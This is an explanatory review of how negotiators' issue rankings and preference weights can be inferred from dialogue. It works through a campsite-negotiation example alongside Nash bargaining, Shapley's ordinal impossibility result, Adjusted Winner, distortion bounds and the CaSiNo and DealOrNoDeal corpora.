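# Inferring preference intensity and issue priorities from negotiation language

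## What it means to care more about one issue than another

People negotiating over several issues at once rarely say in numbers how much each issue matters to them. Anyone who wants to know, such as the other side, a mediator or a program bargaining on someone's behalf, has to infer it from what the parties say and the deals they propose. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the late 1990s under the name opponent modelling. The name is a little unfortunate because a good model of the other side can leave both sides better off, as Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*. Psychologists came to the same problem by asking why people so often miss deals that would benefit both sides.

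*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) paired online participants as campsite neighbours who had to divide three extra packages each of food, water and firewood. Each participant had a private ranking of the three. In one dialogue between two campers, here called Ana and Ben, Ana asks what Ben would like. He says he would like some firewood to start with, because his group enjoys a big fire. Ana does not care much about fires and would "much rather have some extra water". Ben answers that water matters a little to him too, but that more food could make up for it, and he offers her all the water in exchange for all the food. Ana refuses because food keeps her group's morale up, and she asks for one package of it. They agree that Ana will get three packages of water and one of food, and Ben will get three of firewood and two of food.

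Ana said she valued water above firewood. Ben was ready to give up all the water to have all the food, so he probably valued food above water. His ranking of food against firewood is less clear. He mentioned firewood first, so a listener who assumed that people mention their top priority first would wrongly rank it highest for him. Ben's private sheet ranked food first, then firewood, then water, while Ana's ranked water first, then food, then firewood. A listener can't tell from what they said how much more Ana wanted water than food, or whether food mattered more to Ben than to her.

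### Option, order and weight

"What does Ana want?" can mean several things. One is which option she prefers on a given issue, where an issue is any one of the matters under negotiation. At the campsite the answer is obvious, because both campers want more of everything. It is less obvious when the issue is a car's delivery date, because one buyer may be in a hurry while another has nowhere to park until June.

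It may also mean her priority order, which ranks the issues by how much they matter to her. Two people can want the same option on every issue and still rank the issues differently, as Ana and Ben do. Or it may mean her issue weights, which are numbers for how much each issue, or one unit of it, counts toward her total satisfaction with a deal. The weights give the priority order and also show how much more one issue matters to her than another.

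Most of the literature ties weights to deals with an additive model:

U(deal) = Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ

Here i runs over the issues, wᵢ is the party's weight for issue i, and vᵢ is the value of what the party gets on that issue. At the campsite vᵢ can simply be the number of packages. Chawla and colleagues gave every participant 5 points for each package of the top-ranked item, 4 for the middle one and 3 for the last, so the weights and the final deal look like this:

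| Issue | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Food | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Firewood | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The deal is worth 5×3 + 4×1 + 3×0 = 19 points to Ana and 3×0 + 5×2 + 4×3 = 22 to Ben. Either would have scored 36 by taking everything. Baarslag and colleagues use weights that add up to one, which changes only the units. Ana's weights become 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, the values become shares of each pile, and her deal is worth 19/36, a little over half of her maximum.

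If Ana's weights were 8, 3 and 1, in the same order as before, the same packages would be worth 27 points out of 36. She would still rank water first, food second and firewood last, and almost everything she said to Ben would fit the new weights as well as the old ones. The exception may be "much" in "much rather", which suggests a large gap but doesn't measure it. Economists call information that gives only an order *ordinal* and information that also gives the relative size of the differences *cardinal*. Weights can't be worked out from an order alone. In the campsite study, a correct ranking does reveal the weights, but only because the researchers fixed the points at 5, 4 and 3 for everybody.

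A known weakness of the additive model is that it treats the value of each issue as independent of the others. For example, dried food is worth less without a fire to cook it on than the model allows. Baarslag and colleagues describe more realistic models, such as ones with extra terms for pairs of issues, but these require estimating many more numbers. A short conversation barely provides enough information to estimate three weights, so most researchers have understandably kept the simple sum.

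### Strong compared with what?

Preference intensity is how strongly a party cares about an issue, compared either with the party's other issues or with how strongly someone else cares about the same issue. For example, food may count twice as much as water to me, or food may matter more to me than to you.

How much more a person cares about one issue than another can be defined by their choices. If food counts twice as much as water to someone, one more package of food pleases them as much as two more of water, and an observer could find the ratio by offering such swaps. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes another method, which uses gambles. In the campsite example, suppose Ana can have either one package of food for certain or a coin toss between one of water and one of firewood. If she takes the food, the step from firewood up to food is larger for her than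 the step from food up to water; if she takes the coin toss, it is smaller. With weights of 5 for water, 4 for food and 3 for firewood, she would be indifferent, while with weights of 8, 3 and 1 she would take the coin toss. The right choice can therefore provide cardinal information, as long as the person chooses by expected satisfaction, which Harsanyi's argument requires.

Comparing how much two people care about an issue is harder, because their weights must share a common unit. In the table, food is worth 5 points to Ben and 4 to Ana. These numbers can be compared because Chawla and colleagues paid both people 8.33 cents a point, which made a package of food worth about 42 cents to Ben and 33 to Ana. Without a common unit, Ben's choices among deals cannot reveal how large his weights are. If they were all multiplied by ten, to 50, 40 and 30, he would still rank every possible deal the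 same way. Making each person's weights add up to one does not solve the problem, because it assumes that getting everything would be worth the same to both. That may not hold if one camper is hungry and the other is well stocked.

Economists have long been wary of comparing satisfaction between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should keep to ordinal comparisons because nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately. Lionel Robbins added in 1932 that no one can look into another person's mind to compare satisfactions. Harsanyi thinks that this school exaggerated the difficulty. Anyone who has a spare concert ticket and wonders which friend would enjoy it most is making such a comparison, which can be meaningful even if people sometimes get it wrong. List (2002) argues in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons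 of Utility Indeterminate?* that observable evidence alone never settles the comparison, but that it can with an added assumption, such as a fixed link between some outward sign and satisfaction. This intermediate position seems right for negotiation. A mediator who concludes from Ben's trembling voice that he needs the food more than Ana does is relying on such an assumption.

Much bargaining doesn't require comparing how strongly two people care. Suppose Ana gives food a weight of 4 and water a weight of 5, while Ben gives food 5 and water 3. If Ana swaps a package of food for Ben's package of water, she gains 5 − 4 = 1 point and he gains 5 − 3 = 2. If Ben's weights were multiplied by ten, he would gain 20 points, and the swap would still help both of them. To find such trades, an observer only needs to know how each person weighs the items relative to one another. In this example, the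 two rankings would be enough, though they wouldn't be for trades in unequal amounts. But to claim that Ben gained more than Ana, or that he should have the food because he needs it more, the observer has to compare the two people.

### What a good guess is worth

Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade logrolling. Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, defines it as each party conceding on its low-priority issues in exchange for concessions on its higher-priority issues. He lists other ways to satisfy both sides, such as increasing the available resources or compensating one party in some unrelated way. Logrolling uses only what is already under negotiation, but it requires information about both parties' priorities, and each party initially knows only its own.

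How much negotiators can jointly gain, called integrative potential, depends on how far their priorities differ. In the campsite task, if both campers have the same ranking, every division of the packages adds up to 36 points, so whatever one gains the other loses. If their rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring items, the best division yields 39 points in total. For rankings further apart, like Ana's and Ben's, it yields 42. Ana and Ben reached 41 because Ana insisted on a package of food that was worth 4 points to her and would have been worth 5 to Ben. Their agreement gave Ana 19 points and Ben 22, a much more even split than the 15 and 27 they would have received from the 42-point division. Cutting every pile in half would have given each of them 18.

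Trading raises the combined score only from 36 to 42 points because the weights 5, 4 and 3 are close together. If one camper had weights of 8, 3 and 1 and the other had the same weights in reverse, the best division would yield 57 points, while an even split would still yield 36. The possible gain from a trade grows with the intensity of the campers' preferences, which a ranking does not show.

People find some of this potential by themselves. Chawla and colleagues report a correlation of 0.425, across all their dialogues, between the integrative potential of a pairing and the points the two campers earned together. Handing out the packages at random would yield 36 points on average whatever the rankings, so joint points must rise with integrative potential because people notice differences in their priorities and trade on them. One participant wrote afterwards that the best thing they did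 was ask about the other camper's preferences, since the other camper had no interest in firewood, the participant's own top priority.

Many negotiators never ask which issues matter most to the other side, because they think they already know. The fixed-pie assumption is the belief that the other side wants the same things and has the same priorities, so that one side can gain only at the other's expense. In two studies reported in *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that most negotiators began by expecting completely opposed interests. Most learning about the other party's interests happened in the first few minutes, and negotiators who learned early earned more than those who learned late. A substantial number failed to notice even issues on which both sides wanted the same outcome.

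The fixed-pie assumption is correct when there is a single issue of equal value to both parties, as Pietroni, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) point out in *Emotions as Strategic Information*. Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The "fixed" pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, argue that people enter multiparty negotiations with a weaker belief in a fixed pie than they bring to two-party ones. Knowing the other side's weights makes it possible to find a good trade but does not guarantee one. Players often fail to find efficient agreements even when every payoff is public, according to Gratch, DeVault and colleagues in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*.

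### Why parties do not simply state their weights

Knowing each other's weights is worth a lot to both sides, but if one party states its weights, the other can use them to demand more. If Ben learned that Ana's weights were 8, 3 and 1, he could offer her all the water only in exchange for all the food and firewood. She would probably agree, since three packages of water would give her 24 of her 36 points. Gratch and colleagues note that players who reveal nothing miss trades that would benefit both, but a player who reveals too much without getting anything back risks being exploited. One remedy is to disclose a little at a time and wait for the other side to do the same.

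Honest disclosure also has to be believed. Pietroni and colleagues use the example of a car salesman who cares more about the delivery date than about the price. He is unlikely to tell the buyer so, although both might profit if he did. Negotiators readily suspect ulterior motives behind what the other side tells them, and they have some reason to, since a party can gain by overstating its needs. Many people also could not state their weights even if they wanted to. Unlike Ana, who had a sheet with three ranks on it, someone weighing salary against holidays and a shorter commute may work out how much of one they would trade for another only when an offer forces a choice.

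Refusals are also ambiguous because turning down an offer depends on both a party's weights and what it would get if the talks failed. Gratch and colleagues note that the other side usually knows neither. A camper who can buy water at a shop down the road will sound as if water hardly mattered. Ana's fallback was poor, since walking away would have given her 5 points and the swap she refused at least 15. She was trying to get a better deal, and a listener who took her refusal as proof that food was her top priority would have been wrong.

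### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the problem in several ways. Theorists work out what one can in principle determine from rankings and from weights. Others collect dialogues in which they know each speaker's true priorities, and test how often a program recovers them from the text. Analysts of language look for the words and arguments that go with a strong preference. Experimenters script a counterpart's behaviour, such as anger about one issue but not another, and measure what people conclude from it. Statisticians start from a range of possible weights and shift probability towards those that fit what a party has said and offered, which in principle produces numerical estimates with a measure of uncertainty. Researchers also run simulations with language models as the negotiators, using issue weights that they set and can change.

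Talk matters more in negotiations between people than in those between programs. Baarslag and colleagues observe that programs may exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, while two people may exchange as few as ten and make up for it by talking about their preferences. The evidence on people is limited, however, because studies often use simplified simulations among strangers, as Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer (2022) note in *Embracing Complexity*, a review of negotiation research. In such studies the experimenter usually assigns the weights, which makes it easy to check a guess against them, and perhaps makes them easier to talk about than the weights people bring from their own lives.

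## Theory: why a ranking of issues is not enough for a fair trade

In their dialogue, Ana and Ben could trade because they ranked the issues differently. Suppose instead that both rank food first, water second and firewood third. There are again three packages of each, and no deal is worth 0 points to either of them. Ana values a package of food at 5 points, water at 4 and firewood at 3. Ben's preferences may be mild, with the same weights as Ana's, or intense, with weights of 10, 1 and 1. (The intense Ben is indifferent between water and firewood. Valuing water slightly more would make his ranking strict without changing anything below.) All nine packages together are worth 36 points to either Ben, so the intense weights aren't just on a larger scale.

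A mediator is considering two deals. In the mixed split, Ana gets two packages of food, one of water and one of firewood, and Ben gets the rest: one of food, two of water and two of firewood. In the trade, Ben gets all the food and Ana gets all the water and firewood. Ana scores 2×5 + 4 + 3 = 17 in the mixed split and 3×4 + 3×3 = 21 in the trade. Ben's score depends on which Ben he is:

| Deal | Ana | Mild Ben | Ana × mild Ben | Intense Ben | Ana × intense Ben |
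|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed split | 17 | 5 + 8 + 6 = 19 | 323 | 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 | 238 |
| Trade | 21 | 3×5 = 15 | 315 | 3×10 = 30 | 630 |

Ben's ranking is the same in both cases, yet he loses 4 points from the trade if he is mild and gains 16 if he is intense. The table includes the products because John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the highest product of the two parties' gains over walking away. By that standard, the mixed split is slightly better if Ben is mild, and the trade is far better if he is intense.

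The mediator could do better than guess without knowing Ben's exact weights. Ben gains 16 points from the trade if he is intense and loses 4 if he is not, so the trade raises his expected score when the chance that he is intense exceeds one in five. But the mediator cannot tell from his ranking whether that chance is one in ten or nine in ten.

### What a ranking does settle

Two parties who rank a pair of items in opposite order both gain from a one-for-one swap, whatever their weights, as in the swap of Ana's food for Ben's water. When their rankings are identical, no one-for-one swap helps both, so any trade that does must be more complicated. Whether Ben would gain by giving up two packages of water for one of food depends on his weights. The mild Ben would lose 8 points and gain 5, while the intense Ben would lose 2 and gain 10.

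Under the additive model, one can say exactly which comparisons a ranking decides. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of packages someone gets of their first, second and third issue, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ the weights. The score can be rewritten as

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ = (w₁ − w₂)·n₁ + (w₂ − w₃)·(n₁ + n₂) + w₃·(n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

The ranking guarantees that w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₃ are not negative, but it doesn't give their sizes. One bundle is therefore certain to be at least as good as another only if it has at least as many packages of the top issue, at least as many of the top two issues combined, and at least as many overall. For Ben, these counts are 1, 3 and 5 in the mixed split and 3, 3 and 3 in the trade. The trade is ahead on the first count and behind on the last, so the ranking doesn't determine which is better for him. That depends on whether a package of food is worth more to him than a package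 of water and one of firewood together.

The same goes for Ana. Her counts are 2, 3 and 4 in the mixed split and 0, 3 and 6 in the trade. The trade is good for her only because her weights are 5, 4 and 3. If she had the intense Ben's weights, her score would fall from 22 points to 6.

### Nash's solution and each party's own scale

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) asked how much two rational people should each expect to get from a bargain. Nash represented their preferences with utilities, which are numbers inferred from choices among gambles. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so if u describes Ana's preferences, a·u + b does too for any positive a. Nash set the value of no deal at zero for both people, which leaves only the unit arbitrary.

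He then laid down three conditions for a solution. No other possible deal may be better for both parties. If some deals that they would not have chosen anyway become unavailable, their choice stays the same. And if the situation looks exactly the same from both sides, both get the same score, which was Nash's way of expressing equal bargaining skill. Only one rule meets all three conditions, namely to choose the deal that maximises

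(U_A − d_A) × (U_B − d_B)

where U is a party's score for the deal and d is the value to that party of walking away.

To prove this, we can choose each person's unit so that the deal with the highest product is worth 1 to both. No deal can then have scores adding up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could toss a suitably weighted coin between it and the deal worth 1 to each, and that gamble would have a product above 1, the highest possible. So all the possible pairs of scores fit inside a square that is symmetrical between the two people and has (1, 1) in the middle of its outer edge. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and equal treatment would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points does not change that choice.

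The choice of units doesn't affect which deal has the higher product, because the comparison depends only on the proportions by which the scores change. Moving from the mixed split to the trade multiplies Ana's score by 1.24 and divides the mild Ben's by 1.27, so the product falls. If all of the mild Ben's weights double, to 10, 8 and 6, both products double, to 646 and 630, and the mixed split still has the higher one. A mediator who added the scores instead would find the deals tied at 36 points before the doubling, but would favor the mixed split by 55 to 51 after it.

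Nash's rule requires the ratios between each party's own weights, and each party's value for walking away on the same scale as those weights, but it does not require knowing whether Ben's points are worth more than Ana's. The value of walking away can matter a good deal. If the mild Ben could get supplies worth 14 points at a shop, he would gain 5 points from the mixed split and only 1 from the trade, and the products would be 85 and 21 instead of 323 and 315.

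Nash's own example has the same additive values. Bill and Jack can barter goods but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 20 − 8 = 12 points and Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5, a product of 60. The whip and the bat are worth 2 points each to both men, so handing them over adds nothing to the combined gain. But if Bill kept them, he would gain 16 and Jack only 1, a product of 16. Nash treats the two scales as arbitrary, so we can't conclude from the points that Bill does better than Jack.

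He also assumed that each bargainer knows the other's tastes completely. Ana and Ben don't, so someone has to estimate the numbers before they can use the rule.

### Shapley's result on purely ordinal bargaining

Shapley (1967, published 1969) argued in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, and proved for two people, that "a mere ranking of preferences" is not adequate for bargaining, even with a cleverer rule, because bargainers must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it".

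*An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players* (Safra and Samet, 2004) sets out three conditions that no rule for choosing a deal between two bargainers can meet together. The rule must be ordinal, so that relabelling either person's scores without changing their order doesn't change which deal is selected. It must be efficient, so that no possible deal is better for both than the one selected. And it must not give one party all the gains. Only four rules are ordinal. One leaves both parties with no deal, and two give all the gains to one party or the other. The fourth gives both parties at once the most each could get if the other gained nothing, which is impossible.

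For example, Ana and Ben can divide a sack of rice in any proportion, and each one's score is their share, from 0 to 1. The efficient pairs of scores are those that add up to 1. If we square Ana's scores and replace each of Ben's scores y with 1 − (1 − y)², both still rank every division as before. An even division, which used to score 0.5 for each, now scores 0.25 for Ana and 0.75 for Ben. But the efficient pairs still add up to 1, so the set of possible scores is the same. A rule that uses only that set must therefore select the same pair of scores, say 0.5 and 0.5. Ana now needs about 71% of the rice to score 0.5, so the rule gives her a different share although nobody's ranking has changed. Her share stays the same only if the rule gives all the rice to one of them, because the rescaling changes every score except 0 and 1.

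Splitting the sack down the middle is fair, efficient and unaffected by any relabelling, but it is not a counterexample to the theorem because it uses the amount of rice, whereas Nash's framework uses only scores. Equal splits are not much help when there are several issues. Halving every pile at the campsite gives Ana and the intense Ben 18 points each, when the trade would give them 21 and 30.

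Shapley's theorem is also about rankings of whole deals, which contain more information than a ranking of issues. If Ben ranked every possible division of the packages, his ranking would show whether he prefers the trade to the mixed split, and under the additive model enough such comparisons would narrow down his weights. Accepting the additive model means going beyond purely ordinal information, because after most relabellings the scores would no longer fit the model. Shapley notes in *Utility comparison and the theory of games* that his argument does not rule out some systems between ordinal and cardinal, and that it does not involve probabilities.

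The impossibility disappears with a third bargainer. Suppose three people can share one unit of something and get nothing if they disagree. Shapley's construction starts from the scores for disagreement, here 0 for everyone. The next step is to find three new scores such that, if any one of them went back to its starting value, the three together would exactly use up what is available. These are 0.5 each. They add up to 1.5, which is too much, so the step is repeated from 0.5, giving 0.25 each, then 0.375, and so on towards a third each. Each step depends only on whether a combination of scores lies exactly at the limit of what is possible, which relabelling cannot change. With two people, the same steps alternate forever between 1 each and 0 each.

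Safra and Samet extended the construction to more than three people. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) describes a game of offers between pairs of players. As the players get more time to agree, the game leads three self-interested bargainers to the same result as the three-person construction. For two people, *Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution* (Radzvilas, 2017) proposes an ordinal rule for cases with a finite list of possible agreements. But for a buyer and a seller in Nash's setting, Shapley's negative result still holds.

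### Asking for the numbers: Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed a procedure, Adjusted Winner, that asks the parties directly for their weights. As NYU's *Adjusted Winner* explains, each party secretly distributes 100 points over the issues or goods in dispute. Each item first goes to whichever party put more points on it. The party whose items total more of its own points then hands over items, or parts of items, until the two totals are equal. It starts with the item for which the ratio of its own points to the other party's is smallest, because there it loses the fewest points for each point the other party gains.

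For Ana and the intense Ben the points for whole piles would be:

| Pile | Ana | Intense Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 41.7 | 83.3 |
| Water | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| Firewood | 25.0 | 8.3 |

The procedure first gives Ben the food, worth 83.3 points to him, and Ana the water and firewood, worth 58.3 points to her. Ben is ahead, so he gives up a fraction t of the food such that 83.3·(1 − t) = 58.3 + 41.7·t, which makes t one fifth. He keeps 2.4 packages, Ana gets 0.6, and each ends with 66.7 points. If Ben's preferences had been mild, he and Ana would have tied on every pile and ended with 50 points each. So the procedure produces quite different deals for two people with the same ranking, and it cannot start from the ranking alone.

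According to Macmillan's *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, the result is always equitable (both parties get the same number of their own points), envy-free (neither would rather have the other's share) and Pareto-optimal (no other division makes one party better off without making the other worse off). *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015) adds the condition that both parties report their points truthfully.

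On the original scale, the adjusted deal gives Ana and the intense Ben 24 points each, for a product of 576. The plain trade gives them 21 and 30 points, for a product of 630. The two methods therefore give different answers on whether Ben should give up some food to even out the scores. A mediator can't apply either method without the weights, but even with full knowledge of them must still choose which principle of fairness to follow.

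NYU suggests that a party allocate its 100 points by first ranking the issues and then judging how much more important each one is than the next. If the first issue is twice as important as the second, and the second is one and a half times as important as the third, the weights are 6:3:2, or about 55, 27 and 18 points. A ranking of three issues leaves out the two ratios between neighboring issues, which are 5:4 and 4:3 for the mild Ben and 10:1 and 1:1 for the intense one. A party can check its points by asking whether various packages worth 50 points feel like half of everything.

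The procedure works on issues as well as goods. NYU applies it to the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, which covered ten issues such as defence rights, compensation and the duration of the treaty. The point values come from a book by the decision analyst Howard Raiffa. The United States puts more points on four issues, Panama puts more on five, and they tie on land and water. After the adjustment, each side has 66 points. An analyst can do this long after the event, but in live talks the parties would first have to agree what the issues are and what winning on each would mean, and NYU expects hard bargaining over that. The issues also have to be independent enough for the points to add up. Since nobody knows beforehand which item will need dividing, all of them have to be divisible. Sun and Talmon propose a version that sells some of the items and shares out the proceeds.

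### Comparing one person with another

Adjusted Winner gives each party 100 points, which fixes how the two are compared by stipulation, even if one is hungry and the other well stocked. Economists have argued for most of a century about whether there is a better way to make such comparisons. Lionel Robbins, often said to have declared them meaningless, held that they rest on value judgements and that science could not establish them. Mises Wire, an outlet whose school rejects such comparisons as unscientific, concedes that Robbins did not rule them out as meaningless. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), a reprint of a 1938 comment, he calls the practical implications of the disagreement very slender.

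In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued for judging outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction, where the weights set how much one person's points count against another's. In his view, whether these weights are objective or a matter of personal judgement depends on how much one knows about the people concerned. For example, a mediator who knows what each camper has eaten this week relies less on personal judgement than one who knows only their rankings.

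Amartya Sen distinguished in 1970 between comparing how well off people are and comparing how much they would gain from a change. Either comparison may be possible without the other. For example, a mediator can be sure that Ben is hungrier than Ana without knowing whether one more package of food would do him more good. Adding up satisfaction requires comparing gains, while favouring the worse-off party requires comparing how well off people are.

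Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends interpersonal comparisons of utility but distinguishes the questions that don't need them. Judging whether a deal leaves room for mutual improvement requires no such comparison, while questions about equality and distribution do. If Ben is intense, he and Ana both gain by moving from the mixed split to the trade, so no comparison is needed. If he is mild, Ana gains 4 points and he loses 4, so whether the move is an improvement overall depends on how his points compare with hers.

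Sorted in this way, the fairness rules make very different demands:

| Rule | What one must know about each party | Comparison between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Swap one for one where rankings are opposite | Priority order | None |
| Leave no deal that is better for both | Ratios between own weights | None |
| Leave nobody envying the other's share | Ratios between own weights | None |
| Maximise the Nash product | Ratios, and the value of walking away | None |
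| Adjusted Winner | Ratios between own weights | By convention: everything is worth 100 points to each |
| Make the worse-off party as well off as possible | Scores on a common scale | How well off each party is |
| Maximise total satisfaction | Scores on a common scale | How much each party gains |

The last two rules give different answers when one party's unit changes. With the mild Ben's original weights, the lower of the two scores is 17 in the mixed split and 15 in the trade, so the mixed split is better for the worse-off party. If his weights are doubled, the lower score is still 17 in the mixed split but 21 in the trade, so the trade is better. Safra and Samet describe an egalitarian rule of this kind, which gives the same answer after a relabelling only if both parties' scores are relabelled in the same way.

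Shapley proposed deriving the comparison between the two parties' gains from the bargain itself rather than assuming it beforehand. In his view, an outcome is acceptable if some pair of scaling factors, one for each party, makes it both equitable and efficient. The trade with the intense Ben passes this test because multiplying Ana's points by 10 and Ben's by 7 gives each of them 210, and no other division has a higher total on those scales. The factors need not correspond to anything in Ana's or Ben's experience, so a mediator can't use them to determine who needs the food more. Still, they explain how two people can reach a deal that both regard as balanced without first settling whether one person's gains can be compared with another's, which has divided economists since the 1930s.

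### How much a ranking can cost

Computer scientists have measured what is lost by deciding from rankings. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced the measure, called distortion. Suppose someone sees only the rankings and picks an outcome. Distortion is the highest total satisfaction that was possible divided by the total that the chosen outcome gives, in the worst case over all the weights that fit the rankings:

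distortion = worst case of (best possible total ÷ total of the chosen outcome)

Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, give an example in which half of a group prefers option a to option b and the other half prefers b to a. The rankings are tied, so suppose a wins. Its supporters may be nearly indifferent, valuing each option at about ½, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. Then a gives about a third of the total satisfaction that b would have given.

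Shah (2026) points out in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* that distortion depends on a common scale because it compares totals, and that rankings alone can't supply that scale. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), the possible loss has no limit for any rule that doesn't use chance unless some assumption is made about scale. Researchers therefore usually assume that each person's values add up to 1, which is the same convention as giving everybody 100 points.

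Halpern and Shah (2021), in *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information*, applied the measure to dividing goods under the additive model, the setting closest to the campsite task. They proved that no rule based on rankings can guarantee a distortion below n when dividing goods among n people. For two parties the bound is 2, so a deal chosen from rankings may give them only half the satisfaction they could have had.

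The proof, like the example of the two Bens, relies on people with identical rankings. Suppose two people are dividing a hundred items. One wants only the first ten, each worth a tenth of her total, and the other values all hundred equally. Both can truthfully rank the items from 1 to 100, since ties can go either way. If the first person gets the ten she wants and the second gets the other ninety, their values total 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. But someone who sees only the rankings can't tell which person is which. However they divide the items, the total averages exactly 1 over the two possibilities, so in at least one of them it is no more than 1. With more items, the ratio of the best total to this one approaches 2.

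Giving everything to one person already reaches that bound, because her total is then 1 and two people can never have more than 2 between them. In the worst case, therefore, complete rankings guarantee no more total satisfaction than no information at all. This division is unfair, but distortion measures only total satisfaction, and only in the worst case. At the campsite, with Ana and the intense Ben, the best division totals 51 points and the mixed split 31, a ratio of about 1.6. With the mild Ben, every division totals 36, so no points are lost.

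### The case for rankings

Most people find it much easier to say which of two things they prefer than to say by how much. Anshelevich and colleagues give this as the main reason why voting systems ask for rankings, and add that people may not know their own numerical values. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) gives the same explanation for why rankings dominate classical economics. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) describes numerical answers as prone to error and mentally burdensome to give. A mediator with a correct ranking may do better than one with confident but wrong weights. If the mediator mistakes the mild Ben for the intense one and talks him into the trade, Ben ends up 4 points worse off than with the mixed split.

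Rankings also avoid the need to compare one person's utility with another's. Some theorists doubt that people have underlying cardinal utilities at all, and *Nash without Numbers* (2026) develops a theory of games that works directly with rankings, without assuming them. A ranking alone may more accurately describe the preferences of someone who has never weighed salary against commuting time.

Rankings are still of some use for fairness. Halpern and Shah discuss a standard called envy-freeness up to one good, which allows a person to envy another's share only if removing a single item from that share would end the envy. The parties can meet this standard by taking turns picking their favourite remaining item. If Ana picks first, she gets two packages of food, one of water and two of firewood, and Ben gets one of food, two of water and one of firewood. The intense Ben values his own share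 at 13 points and hers at 23. Without one package of food, her share would also be worth 13 to him, so the division just meets the standard.

But it gives the two of them only 33 points in total, when 51 were possible. This is the ordinal approach's weakness for negotiators, who want more than an acceptable way to divide things. In Halpern and Shah's analysis, adding the fairness requirement makes the worst-case loss grow with the square of the number of people, unless the rule is allowed to use chance. Taking turns protects Ben from being badly cheated, but it also prevents him from trading everything else he has for all the food.

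Asking people a few questions about exact values can narrow the gap between rankings and full weights. Anshelevich and colleagues report that in elections with m candidates, the best deterministic rule that uses only rankings can lose a factor that grows as m². *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) describes earlier work in which voters also answer a few questions about exact values. One such question per voter reduces the growth from m² to m, and on the order of (log m)² questions per voter are enough to keep the loss within a constant factor, however many candidates there are.

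Ben may not need to give any number. A mediator could ask whether he would trade two packages of water and two of firewood for two of food. The mild Ben would say no and the intense Ben would say yes. Ben only has to choose between two bundles, but because they are uneven, we can learn something about the size of his weights from his answer. We can learn the same kind of thing from his response to any uneven offer Ana makes during the negotiation, provided that he answers honestly and isn't holding out for more.

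## Corpus studies: predicting a negotiator's priority order from dialogue

Most researchers who work with recorded negotiations have tried to build programs that read a conversation and predict the order in which one speaker ranks the issues. This is easier than estimating the size of the speaker's weights, which responses to uneven offers can partly reveal. These researchers have mainly used two dialogue collections, CaSiNo and DealOrNoDeal, which record every speaker's true preferences.

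### The two collections

Ana and Ben's conversation comes from CaSiNo, which contains 1,030 dialogues between 846 people. Chawla and colleagues recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants first watched a video that advised them to open with high offers, discuss their preferences and give personal reasons for their demands. Each then received a random priority order and wrote an argument for each rank, drawing on their own camping experience. Ana argued for water because her group goes on runs. To keep people's real views about food and firewood from interfering, the researchers said that the campsite had already supplied the essentials and only extras were left to divide.

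Because the orders are random, the highest possible joint score is 36 points for about a sixth of the pairs, 39 for a third and 42 for the remaining half.

DealOrNoDeal is older and larger. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divide a total of five to seven books, hats and balls. The dialogues cover 2,236 scenarios, each with its own set of items and its own values for the two players. The values are random whole numbers, chosen so that all the items together are worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one player, and some items are worth something to both. Both players score zero if they fail to agree. About 80% of the pairs agreed on a deal, and in 77% of those deals neither player could have done better without the other doing worse.

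So DealOrNoDeal players with the same ranking can have very different weights. Suppose there are one book, two hats and three balls. Four sets of values add up to 10 points and rank a book above a hat and a hat above a ball:

| Book | Each hat | Each ball | Change in score from giving up the book for both hats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

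Two of these players should refuse the swap and two should accept it.

DealOrNoDeal players take an average of 6.6 turns of fewer than eight words each, while the campers exchange 11.6 messages of around 20 words. Chawla and colleagues give "i need the book and the balls you can have the hat" as a typical line. They attribute the short exchanges to the arbitrary items, since no player can give the other a reason for wanting a hat.

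### How the 2022 ranker works

Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, built a program that reads a dialogue from one negotiator's side and predicts the other's priority order. From Ana's side, it predicts Ben's order after each of his messages, using the dialogue up to and including that message. Every dialogue provides two test cases, because the program can also take Ben's side and predict Ana's order.

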